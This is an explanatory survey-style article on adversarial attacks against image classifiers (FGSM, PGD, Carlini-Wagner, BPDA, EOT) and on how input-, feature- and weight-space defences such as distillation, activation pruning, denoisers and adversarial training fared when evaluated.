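# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers and defences in feature space

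## What an attack changes and where a defence can act

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "truck". An adversarial attack changes the picture slightly, often by too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns the wrong label. Since about 2012 the best classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are easy to fool in this way. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet, then the leading image network, labelled correctly, and searched for small pixel changes that would make it label them "ostrich". Such searches succeeded for every network they studied and every image they tried.

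Adversarial changes can reduce accuracy far more than much larger random noise. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a simple network fell to 0% accuracy under adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

Researchers have proposed many defences since then, but most have not held up. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly found most published defences to rest on wrong or incomplete tests. Feature-space defences act on the features, which are the numbers the network computes between the image and its answer. Other defences clean up the image beforehand or change how the network is trained, usually through adversarial training, in which the developer trains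 the network on attacked images. Many feature-space defences also include adversarial training, so when one holds up, it isn't obvious whether the change to the features or the training is responsible.

### The classifier as a chain of layers

CIFAR-10 is a standard test collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. A network passes this list of numbers, $x$, through a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned offsets, and applies a simple non-linear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest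 probability becomes the label.

One can cut the chain at any layer and write the classifier as

$$f(x) = h(g(x)),$$

where $g(x)$ holds the features at the cut and $h$ is everything after it. For a late cut, $h$ is little more than a linear classifier. It helps to picture the features as a single point in a space with many dimensions, not as a row of separate detectors. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the images that produce the highest value in one hidden unit, then for the images that score highest on a random mixture of units, and found the two sets about equally easy to interpret.

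The same split can be used to define an adversarial example. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) treats the network and a human annotator as two classifiers, each with its own feature extraction. An image is adversarial if it stays close to the original in the human's feature space and keeps the human's label, while the network's label changes. Because nobody can compute the human's features, in practice researchers measure closeness in pixels and hope that this is a good enough substitute.

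### What the attacker may do

A claim that a defence works can be tested only if its designers have stated which attackers it should stop. Security researchers call this statement a threat model, and Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The attacker's capability depends mostly on a budget $\epsilon$. The attacker may submit any image $x'$ with $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $D$ measures its distance from the original image $x$. The most common measure is the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single colour value. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker change all 3,072 colour values at once, each by up to 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Some attacks instead use the $L_2$ norm, which is Euclidean distance, or the $L_0$ count of altered pixels.

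Budgets of this kind are a simplification, and Carlini and colleagues admit that the threat model is highly limited. A real attacker might put a sticker on the object or rotate it. They argue that a network which fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, though resisting tiny changes does not guarantee that it will resist realistic ones. The size of the budget also matters. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) noticed that an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, so the attack used in that paper must have been too weak.

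An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label $t$ chosen in advance, which is harder. How much harder depends on $t$, since an image of a cat may need a smaller change to be classified as "dog" than as "truck". Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore reported results for the easiest target, the hardest one and a random one.

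Defenders have most often been tempted to cheat in what they assume the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. Designs leak, and an attacker without access to the weights can often train a substitute network and use it to build an attack that also works on the original. Defenders may still keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, provided that they can easily replace it and that nobody can work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each image meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can compare observed with expected outputs and subtract it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires any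 credible threat model to assume at least that the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm and may query the network.

The attacks discussed here target a network that has already been trained. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, class tampering with the training data as a poisoning attack. Poisoning attacks require different defences.

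### How attackers find the change

Training a network and attacking it both use a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network with weights $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ of an image $x$ a low probability. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on a fixed set of images, while an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Both use backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a network, to find the direction of the adjustment.

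The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per colour value, and the sign of each entry shows which way to move that value to raise the loss. FGSM ignores the size of each entry and moves every value by the full $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.1, which is more than ten times the smallest step in an 8-bit image, it raised one network's error rate to 87%. A targeted attack computes the loss for the target label $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

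One step is optimal only if the loss is a straight slope within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption. It takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ returns the result to the permitted region. For an $L_\infty$ budget, this means clipping each colour value to within $\epsilon$ of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget. To test whether the starting point mattered, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five images per dataset. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that there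 could be isolated points with higher loss that PGD does not find.

Their CIFAR-10 results show why the choice of attack matters. An adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. With a budget of 8/255 for every attack, the same network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the bound loose.

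Carlini and Wagner turned the question round. PGD fixes the budget and looks for the most harmful image inside it. Their attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds at all:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\delta\|_p + c\cdot \ell(x+\delta) \quad\text{with}\quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

The first term keeps the change $\delta$ small. The second is positive while the attack fails and reaches zero once the network outputs the target label. The constant $c$ therefore sets how large a change the attacker will accept in order to succeed. They used bisection to search for the smallest $c$ for which the attack still worked.

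What to use for $\ell$ made a surprising difference. They tried seven candidates, and the best needed changes about a third as large as the worst. The worst was the cross-entropy loss, the one that researchers had suggested most often until then. Softmax probabilities go nearly flat when a network is confident: the average gradient around a clean image was about $2^{-20}$, against $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A constant large enough to get the search moving is then far too large once it arrives. The winning candidate skips the softmax and works on the logits $Z$, measuring how far the best other class is ahead of the target:

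$$\ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\Big).$$

An attacker's objective can include any quantity inside the network, not only the final output, as long as its gradient with respect to the image is available. FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack are old by the standards of the field, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still introduces them as its basic methods.

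### Three places to defend

A defender can act on the image, the features or the weights. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) describes examples of each.

An input-space defence transforms or screens the image before the classifier processes it. JPEG compression is one of the simplest examples. It leaves the classifier unchanged and removes fine detail that people barely notice, along with some of the adversarial change.

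Feature-space defences read, alter or constrain the features, including the logits. Because adversarial changes make the features noisy, one design inserts denoising blocks between the layers. A block $m$ smooths the features before the next layer uses them, so the network computes $h(m(g(x)))$ instead of $h(g(x))$.

Adversarial training is the main weight-space defence. It changes the learned parameters and nothing else, so that anyone who received the finished network would find an ordinary architecture that runs in the ordinary way. Formally, the developer looks for weights that do well against the worst permitted change:

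$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In practice PGD supplies an approximate answer to the inner maximum.

Adversarial training is the first defence that is awkward to classify by where it acts. It perturbs inputs, but only during training. Afterwards, the defence leaves each image unchanged and exists only in $\theta$.

A loss on features is harder to place. One method in Akhtar and colleagues' survey penalises the difference between the features of a clean image and those of its adversarial version. In simplified form, with a weight $\lambda$ on the penalty, the developer minimises

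$$L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2.$$

The effect is again entirely in the weights, but this counts as a feature-space defence because it works by constraining $g$. The formula also includes a classification loss on an adversarial image $x'$, which is adversarial training. Measuring what the penalty adds requires retraining with $\lambda$ set to zero and everything else unchanged, then attacking both networks equally hard.

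Unless something fixes the scale of the features, training can also lower a penalty of this sort without making the network any more robust. Halving every feature and doubling the weights applied to them leaves the network's outputs unchanged but halves the distance $\|g(x') - g(x)\|$. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the scale change in the other direction when they perturbed hidden layers directly during training. In networks with unbounded activations, the activations became very large, which left the perturbation small by comparison.

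*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reduces the colour depth of an image or blurs it, runs the classifier on both the original and the squeezed version, and rejects the image if the two predictions differ by more than a threshold. The name is misleading because the "features" are the input pixels. The method does not change the network, so it belongs with defences that act on the input, such as JPEG compression.

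When a defence acts also matters. Some defences act only during training and leave nothing extra to run afterwards. Others run at inference, when the trained network classifies a new image, where they add computing time and give the attacker one more component to study. Denoising blocks act at both stages, because they learn their parameters during training and then process every image.

| Defence | What it works on | When it acts | Class |
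|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | pixels | inference | input-space |
| Feature squeezing | pixels, then compares predictions | inference | input-space |
| Denoising blocks | features | training and inference | feature-space |
| Loss on feature differences | features, by way of the weights | training | feature-space |
| Adversarial training | weights, by way of perturbed images | training | weight-space |

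Surveys draw these lines differently. Chattopadhyay and colleagues put changes to architecture and training in a single category, "model modification", which ranges from gradient penalties to detectors built into the network. Akhtar and colleagues separate adversarial training from other changes to the model, but say that the boundary is often abstract and that developers can combine adversarial training with nearly any other defence. These groupings are reasonable for a catalogue but less helpful to someone who wants to know where the robustness came from.

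### Why the features are within the attacker's reach

An attacker can alter pixels but cannot write directly to a hidden layer. The features there therefore seem protected, which makes a defence inside the network appealing.

They aren't, because the features are a function of the image. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_{g} L,$$

where $\nabla_g L$ is the direction in which the features should move to raise the loss, and the matrix $J_g(x)$ records how each feature responds to each pixel. Backpropagation computes the whole product automatically. Adding a denoising block lengthens the chain by one link, and a white-box attacker simply differentiates through that link too. A block with no useful gradient will stop this calculation, but the result may be mere gradient masking: the adversarial images still exist, and only the usual way of finding them has failed.

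The attacker's limit applies to pixels, however, and one might expect small changes in the pixels to produce small changes in the features. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why they need not. Take a single linear feature $w^\top x$ with $n$ weights of average size $m$. If the attacker moves each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, every contribution has the same sign and the feature shifts by $\epsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image and weights of size 0.05, that is

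$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.05 \times 3{,}072 \approx 4.8.$$

Each colour value contributes less than 0.002 to this change in the feature. If the sign of each weight were random and the pixel values were spread around the middle of their range, the feature would typically have a magnitude of about 1.5, so the attack could move it by three times its typical magnitude.

Random noise within the same budget has a much smaller effect because most of the contributions cancel. If each colour value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the feature typically shifts by about 0.09, some 55 times less than under the attack. For this reason, a network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on images with random noise still had an error rate of 86.2% on FGSM examples, hardly better than the 89.4% of a network without such training.

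The arithmetic overstates the shift in a typical early feature. It assumes a feature that draws on all 3,072 inputs, as is typical of a fully connected layer, but the first layer of a modern image network usually consists of small filters. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and at the same weight size the attack shifts its output by only 0.04. Large shifts in such a network have to build up over many layers.

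Researchers disagree about whether deep networks are linear enough for this account to explain their weakness. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from clean images to their adversarial versions and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. By contrast, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes an exact count of a ReLU network's linear pieces along a line, and the FGSM direction crossed more of them than a random direction did. The two findings are compatible, since a path made of many short segments can still be nearly straight. But the second rules out the simplest version of the account, in which an image and its adversarial copy lie on the same linear piece.

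Linear or not, a general bound covers how far the features can move. The Lipschitz constant $K$ of $g$ is the largest possible ratio of feature change to input change, so that

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\| \le K\,\|\delta\|.$$

The bound is exact in the worked example. With Euclidean distances, $K$ is the length of the weight vector, which is $0.05\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 2.8$, and the attacker's change has length $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 1.7$. Their product is again 4.8.

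If the constant $K$ were small enough, small perturbations could not change the label. Applied to the logits, the bound means that a change $\delta$ moves them by at most $K\|\delta\|$. If the top class leads the runner-up by a margin $M$, the smallest move that closes the gap lowers the top logit by $M/2$ and raises the other by $M/2$, a distance of $M/\sqrt{2}$. The label therefore stays the same whenever $K\|\delta\| < M/\sqrt{2}$. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) states this condition as a formal guarantee.

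For a deep network, though, the constant is hard to determine. Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound for each layer of AlexNet and noted that the product of these bounds is an upper bound for the whole network. Their figures range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and the product of all eight, leaving out AlexNet's normalisation layers, is about 790,000. If the top two logits differ by 10, the guarantee covers only changes of length up to 0.000009, whereas moving one colour value by one step out of 255 is a change of length 0.004. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one proves that there are none nearby.

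Part of the excess comes from the multiplication, which assumes that every layer stretches its input by the maximum and that all layers do so in the same direction. The bound also covers every possible input. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that a network may be much flatter around a given image than its global constant suggests, so a local constant, valid only within the budget, gives a more useful guarantee. A developer could instead train the network to keep the product small, but this restricts what the network can compute. For example, the absolute value function $|x|$ never changes faster than its input, so its true constant is 1, but *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) shows that no ReLU network that computes it can have a layer-by-layer bound below 2.

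## 2014–2018: The first defences and the problem of hidden gradients

The 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples also outlined two defences. One followed from its layer-by-layer analysis of AlexNet. Neither the ReLU nor max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, can push two sets of features further apart. In an ordinary layer, only the weight matrix can do this, and it can multiply the distance between them by at most its largest singular value. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising this limit for every layer during training, but reported no experiment with the penalty.

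Szegedy and colleagues trained a small digit classifier on ordinary data mixed with a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for dropout, two standard ways to prevent overfitting. The error improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of each hidden layer and trained the layers above on the result. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help more than perturbing pixels, so the earliest adversarial training already involved features. However, they measured this error on ordinary digits and gave no figure for how well the network resisted attacks. Generating each adversarial example also required a run of L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, which Goodfellow and colleagues considered too computationally demanding for practical training.

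### Deep contractive networks

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, to turn adversarial digits back into the originals. This reduced the classifiers' error on these digits from nearly 100% to under 10%. They then attacked the autoencoder and classifier as a single network and found it easier to fool than the classifier alone, with changes about 40% to 60% smaller. They concluded that an attacker can always backpropagate through a preprocessing step.

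They therefore tried to make the classifier itself less sensitive. Ideally they would have penalised the derivative of the output with respect to the image, but this was expensive to compute, so they penalised each layer separately. With $h_0$ as the image, $h_1$ to $h_H$ as the hidden layers and $h_{H+1}$ as the output, a deep contractive network minimises, summed over the training images,

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{j=1}^{H+1} \lambda_j \left\| \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}} \right\|.$$

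Keeping every layer's derivative small also keeps their product small, and that product is the derivative of the whole network. The penalty resembles the one Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, but it measures sensitivity at the training images rather than over all possible inputs. It is also harder to reduce trivially than a penalty on feature distance alone. Halving one layer's features halves one term but doubles the next, so rescaling alone can't bring the sum to zero. However, the network has to discard information. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a tension between the classification loss, which requires useful information about the image, and the penalty, which falls as the network discards information.

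The contractive penalty made attacks only slightly harder. Across four digit classifiers, the average distortion an attacker needed grew by 8% to 27%, while the error on clean digits rose by up to half a percentage point. The attack still succeeded on every image. Training with random noise in the input and hidden layers gave much of the same gain. For one network, the average distortion was 0.087 after ordinary training, 0.099 with noise and 0.102 with the penalty. These figures may overstate the benefit, because Gu and Rigazio used one trade-off constant for each network instead of searching for the smallest successful distortion of each image.

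### Defensive distillation and saturated scores

Distillation was originally a way to compress a network: a small network learns from the probabilities that a large one assigns, not from the bare labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by giving both networks the same architecture. The method depends on a softmax with a temperature $T$:

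$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{Z_l(x)/T}}.$$

A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The developer trains a first network at a high temperature, records its probabilities for every training image, and trains a second network on those probabilities at the same temperature. When the second network classifies new images, the developer sets the temperature $T$ back to 1.

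Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation against an attack that uses gradients to pick a few pixels and changes them greatly. At $T = 100$, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy fell by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients shrank by factors of up to $10^{30}$, which they took as evidence that the network had become smoother. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM.

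A less encouraging explanation for the small gradients is that the softmax saturates after training. During training, the softmax divides the logits by $T = 100$, so the network learns logits roughly 100 times larger to compensate. Once $T$ returns to 1, these large logits make one probability almost exactly 1 and the rest almost exactly 0. With two classes, if the larger logit leads by $m$, the derivative of the larger probability with respect to this lead is about $e^{-m}$. This is 0.007 for a lead of 5 and about $10^{-217}$ for a lead of 500, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point.

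Lowering a distilled network's temperature from $T = 100$ to $T = 1$ removes the gradient but doesn't change the label the network gives any image, because dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. The network therefore has the same adversarial examples at both temperatures.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured how much distillation increased the logits. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary digit classifier and to 482 in a distilled one. They divided the logits by the distillation temperature $T$ again before computing gradients and made two other minor changes to the pixel attack. The modified attack made the distilled network assign a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of images, changing about 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86%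 of the time against an ordinary network and changed 45 pixels, though they noted that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack against distillation.

The original pixel attack failed for a reason other than saturation. It took gradients of the logits, which don't saturate, but it gave equal weight to changes in every logit, including those of classes the network was very unlikely to predict. Larger logits made this flaw worse. Carlini and Wagner's attack on logits, published a month later, used a loss that depends only on the leading class and the target, and it succeeded in 100% of cases on both distilled and ordinary networks. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) found that much simpler attacks could also get past distillation.

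### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Distillation is an example of gradient masking. By 2018, researchers routinely tested new defences with iterative attacks such as PGD, and many new defences appeared to resist them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The three researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, under the threat model that each defence's designers had chosen.

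Obfuscated gradients come in three kinds. The first kind, shattered gradients, are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative. Reducing an image from 256 brightness levels to 8, for example, replaces every value within a range with a single value. A small change to a pixel within a range has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. At the boundary between two ranges the output jumps, and no gradient exists.

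Their answer was Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended classifier exactly as it is, but replaces the troublesome step $s$ with a smooth stand-in when computing gradients. A step that cleans an image without changing it much satisfies $s(x) \approx x$, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

$$\nabla_x f(s(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u = s(x)}.$$

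The stand-in works because the staircase rises, over its whole range, at the same average rate as a straight line. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors matter little over many steps. The real operation has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the stand-in there too, the attack became much weaker or failed.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices for each image. A gradient computed for one set of choices may be useless for the next. Here the attacker can use Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws $t_1, \dots, t_k$:

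$$\nabla_x \,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

The attacker doesn't need to know which random numbers the defence will draw, only their distribution.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long optimisation loop before classifying, because multiplying many derivatives together can give a number that is nearly zero or enormous. An attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by replacing it with a stand-in, as in BPDA, or by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

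### Image transformations and activation pruning

One of the nine papers, by Guo and colleagues, tried to defend classifiers by transforming the input image. It tested five transformations on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes: cropping and rescaling, reducing the colour depth, JPEG compression, dropping random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly, and rebuilding the image from small patches of clean images. The best of them kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack in the paper, which allowed a normalised $L_2$ change of 0.01. Guo and colleagues attributed this especially to randomness in the transformations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then broke the defences, using EOT against cropping, BPDA against colour reduction and JPEG, and both together against the last two. Accuracy fell to 0% even under the smallest limit on image changes that Guo and colleagues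 had considered, and the classifier gave every attacked image the wrong label that the attackers had chosen.

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, put the randomness into the features. For each layer of a trained network, stochastic activation pruning (SAP) gives feature $h_j$ a probability in proportion to its size:

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}.$$

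It then draws $r$ features with replacement and sets every feature it never drew to zero. To compensate, it divides each remaining feature by $1-(1-p_j)^r$, the chance of drawing that feature at least once, so that each feature keeps its value on average. Because it usually keeps large features, the method works on a trained network without retraining. Dropout would damage such a network because it removes large and small features equally often.

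On CIFAR-10, SAP lowered clean accuracy from 89.8% to 83.3%. Under an iterative attack with a budget of 4/255, its accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 31.0% for the undefended network. But adversarial images computed on the undefended network lowered SAP's accuracy to 50.8%, so an attacker who knew the whole defence did worse than one who ignored it. Dhillon and colleagues correctly attributed this to the noise and computation involved in attacking a randomised network, but it also meant that the 76.7% figure was weak evidence of how robust the network was.

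Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged ten gradients per step and reduced accuracy to 9% at about the same budget and to 0% at 8/255. The published SAP experiments include an iterative attack that also averages ten gradients, although Athalye, Carlini and Wagner wrote that Dhillon and colleagues had tested SAP only with single-step attacks. The iterative attack took four steps at a budget of 4/255, while Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran theirs for at least 100. They also fixed a numerical fault that made the gradients explode, because SAP divides by a number close to zero when features are very small.

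This fault may explain a difference that Dhillon and colleagues left unexplained. They had tried several other kinds of randomness, including random noise on the weights and on the features, and none gave any robustness. Those alternatives don't divide by a quantity that depends on the image and can come close to zero.

Of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, one was a detector that reads hidden layers. Another, Defense-GAN, was partly broken and kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The results for the other five were as follows.

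| Defence | Works on | What obscured the gradient | Budget | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | pixels | steps with no slope | 8/255 | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations | pixels | steps with no slope, randomness | $L_2$, 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | pixels | randomness | 8/255 | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | pixels | a very long computation | 8/255 | 46% | 9% |
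| Stochastic activation pruning | features | randomness | 4/255 | 77% | 9% |

Whether a defence acted on the input image or on the network's features made little difference. Random cropping of images and random pruning of features both only made the gradient noisy, so attackers could defeat either one by averaging the gradient over many runs. A failed gradient attack is therefore evidence of robustness only if the gradients were useful to the attacker.

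Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed signs that they are not:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the model succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The original results for both SAP and thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial images computed on another network.

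### The representation-guided denoiser

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, criticised contractive networks and distillation for masking gradients. Their defence cleaned each image with an ordinary, fully differentiable network before passing it to an ImageNet classifier.

A denoiser trained to restore the original pixels had hardly helped. At a budget of 4/255 it raised accuracy from 14.5% to 20.0%. It removed much of the noise, but the classifier amplified what was left from layer to layer, until the disturbance at the top was almost as large as without cleaning. Liao and colleagues therefore compared features instead of pixels. If $\hat{x}$ is the cleaned version of an adversarial image and $x$ the original, their denoiser minimises

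$$\|g(\hat{x}) - g(x)\|_1,$$

where $g$ gives either the last convolutional features or the logits of the fixed classifier. Accuracy with the logit version was 75.2% at 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255, against 76.2% on clean images. A version based on features won the defence track of a 2017 competition with 107 teams.

Measured in pixels, the denoiser's outputs were further from the original images than the adversarial images had been. The denoiser removed part of the attacker's change and added a change of its own that made the image easier to classify. The method falls between input-space and feature-space defences because it used features only to guide training and transformed pixels when it ran.

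In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran standard PGD through Liao and colleagues' denoiser and the classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0% at 4/255, and the classifier gave every image the wrong label they had chosen for it. They needed neither BPDA nor EOT. Liao and colleagues had tested their defence with attacks that targeted the classifier without its denoiser. They called these attacks "white-box", though a footnote in their paper acknowledged that the proper term was "oblivious". Carlini and Wagner had used that term for an extremely weak attacker, whom any defence should resist but some did not. Gu and Rigazio had attacked their own autoencoder end to end in 2014, and the same test would have revealed the weakness of Liao and colleagues' defence.

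### Why adversarial training held up

Of the nine ICLR defences, the two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The stronger was that of Mądry and colleagues, which approximately solves the min-max problem of adversarial training by alternating between the attacker's side and the developer's. For each batch of training images, the algorithm

1. runs PGD against the current weights to find a change $\delta^*$ within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible;
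2. updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed images, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y)$, where $\eta$ is the step size;
3. discards these images and starts again with the next batch.

By Danskin's theorem, the second step would follow the exact gradient of the worst-case loss if PGD found the true maximum and that maximum were unique. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the theorem justifies this step in principle but does not guarantee that the gradient is exact. With seven PGD steps per batch, training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

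On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could reduce the accuracy of an adversarially trained network only to 47%, in line with what Mądry and colleagues had reported. Their attacks succeeded on many images, so the network's gradients still led to adversarial examples. The trained network contains no random step, step function or long iterative computation that would hide its gradients, and Mądry and colleagues had also checked for all the warning signs of hidden gradients. Like any accuracy measured under attack, 47% is only an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy.

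The attack used in training has to be strong and target the current network. Training against a weak attack can produce a network whose gradients point in the wrong direction. Mądry and colleagues also noted that training on adversarial images from other, similar networks gives no real protection against white-box PGD. Liao and colleagues' denoiser had the same weakness because they trained it on 210,000 adversarial images, all computed in advance on undefended classifiers.

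Researchers had found adversarial training difficult at the scale of ImageNet, and training only on $L_\infty$ changes gave limited protection against changes measured in other ways. Still, it accounted for most of the robustness that remained in the combined defences. The accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30% under BPDA, below the 47% of adversarial training alone, probably because its designers had trained it against a weaker attack. PixelDefend, which moves each image towards one that a generative model considers more likely, did not make an adversarially trained classifier more robust. SAP appeared to add nearly 8 percentage points at budgets of 16/255 and 32/255, but Dhillon and colleagues measured this with a single-step attack, and they saw almost no difference at small budgets.

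The other method to hold up, cascade adversarial training by Na and colleagues, did include a constraint on features. It pulled the logits of clean and adversarial images together, and trained on a mixture of single-step examples and stored examples from an earlier network. Its accuracy against perturbations of about 4/255 was 16%, compared with over 70% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. The two methods also produce their training images differently, so it is unclear from the comparison whether matching the logits helped.

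## 2015–2022: Attacks that target internal features

The attacks that broke the early defences all computed their loss from the network's final scores. An attacker can also compute it from a hidden layer's activations. This matters for feature-space defences because many of them assume that an attacked image will produce abnormal activations even when it looks normal to a person.

### Copying another image's features

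Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started from two photographs of different classes, a source $x$ and a guide $x_g$. They changed the source slightly until its features at a chosen layer resembled those of the guide:

$$\min_{x'}\; \|g(x') - g(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

"Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations" (Sabour et al., 2015) uses the term "feature adversary" for an image changed slightly so that its features inside a network closely match those of a different image. Each pixel could usually change by at most 10/255. Most experiments used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and the attack usually matched the 4,096 features in its last hidden layer.

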